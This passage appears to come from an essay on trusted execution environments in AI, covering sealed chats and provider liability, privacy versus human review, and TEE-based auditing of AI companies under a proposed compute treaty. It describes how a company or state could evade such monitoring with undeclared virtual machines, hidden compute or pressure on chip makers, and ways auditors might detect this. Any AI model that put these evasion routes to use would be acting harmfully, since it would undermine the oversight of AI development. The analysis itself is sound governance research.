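Sealing conversations so that the provider can't read them may also reduce its legal risk. People suing chatbot companies over suicides and violence argue that the companies knew, or should have known, what their systems could do. Christakis and his co-authors summarize the possible effect of sealed conversations as "no knowledge, no liability". A court might still reason that a company can learn from its own tests, without reading anyone's chats, that a model gives dangerous answers. If courts accept the "no knowledge" defense, companies will have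 a reason to adopt TEEs that has little to do with privacy.

There is no agreement on whether user privacy or human review should take priority. *Meta AI’s Incognito Chat* argues that Meta made the right trade-off by giving up human review. That seems reasonable for a text-only assistant that answers personal questions. It is harder to justify for a model that can find new software flaws or help design a pathogen, because one undetected malicious user could do enormous damage.

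### TEEs as a way to monitor AI companies

A regulator could also use TEEs to check what an AI company is doing without reading its users' conversations. Gloria Z (2026) examines this idea in *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*, which comes from a MIRI fellowship and does not necessarily represent MIRI's views.

Gloria Z notes that an auditor can check a TEE the same way a user's phone does. Suppose an agreement requires an AI company to run safety classifiers on every prompt, check users' ages and record how much computing each job uses. The company puts these rules into the approved program. The auditor can then read the program and check the attestation report to confirm that the rules are in force, without seeing any prompts. On this view, a private service could be easier to audit than an ordinary one.

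The auditor also needs to know that the company has declared all its computing, and a TEE can't establish that. Attestation covers one virtual machine, and the company could start another on the same hardware with no monitoring at all. Even a small undeclared share matters. Gloria Z considers a data centre with 10,000 GPUs, each doing 10¹⁵ operations per second, that secretly uses 1% of its capacity:

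```
100 GPUs × 10^15 operations per second = 10^17 per second
10^24 / 10^17 = 10^7 seconds, or about 116 days
```

In about four months, the hidden share would reach 10²⁴ operations, the strict limit in a treaty that MIRI has proposed. To find it, auditors could compare the declared work with the data centre's electricity use and network traffic, or rerun randomly chosen jobs. They could also demand a quick calculation that a GPU can finish in time only if the declared model is already in its memory. Researchers have tried some of these methods on small models, but not on frontier models in production.

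The adversary is also much stronger than a dishonest cloud administrator. A country that wants to break a treaty has its own data centres, can tap the memory of its own servers, and may be able to pressure a chip maker. Gloria Z thinks most known attacks can be fixed with enough work and that the chip makers' keys are the biggest open question. Few governments would trust a rival's chip maker to guard the keys that sign attestation reports. Open chip designs such as OpenTitan let outsiders inspect the hardware, but they don't show who holds the keys to a finished chip.

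Gloria Z hopes that commercial demand for private AI will pay for much of this work. It will probably pay for audits, reproducible builds and better software. But as Gloria Z acknowledges, a company gains little from protecting a consumer service against a hostile state, so governments would have to pay for that protection.

### What developers have committed to

The firmest public commitments concern user data. Apple has committed to publishing all the software that runs in PCC, including on Google's machines, and its devices will reject any software that Apple hasn't approved. Under Meta's own rule, any attempt to weaken Private Processing must either stop the data from flowing or become publicly discoverable. Google's plans for outside inspection and Cohere's plan to release its code are less firm, because neither company gave a date when announcing them.

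On protecting weights, Anthropic's paper with Pattern Labs only repeats RAND's advice for SL4 and SL5. That advice doesn't commit Anthropic to protecting any particular model with a TEE, and because it applies only "when available", each developer can decide when the hardware is good enough.
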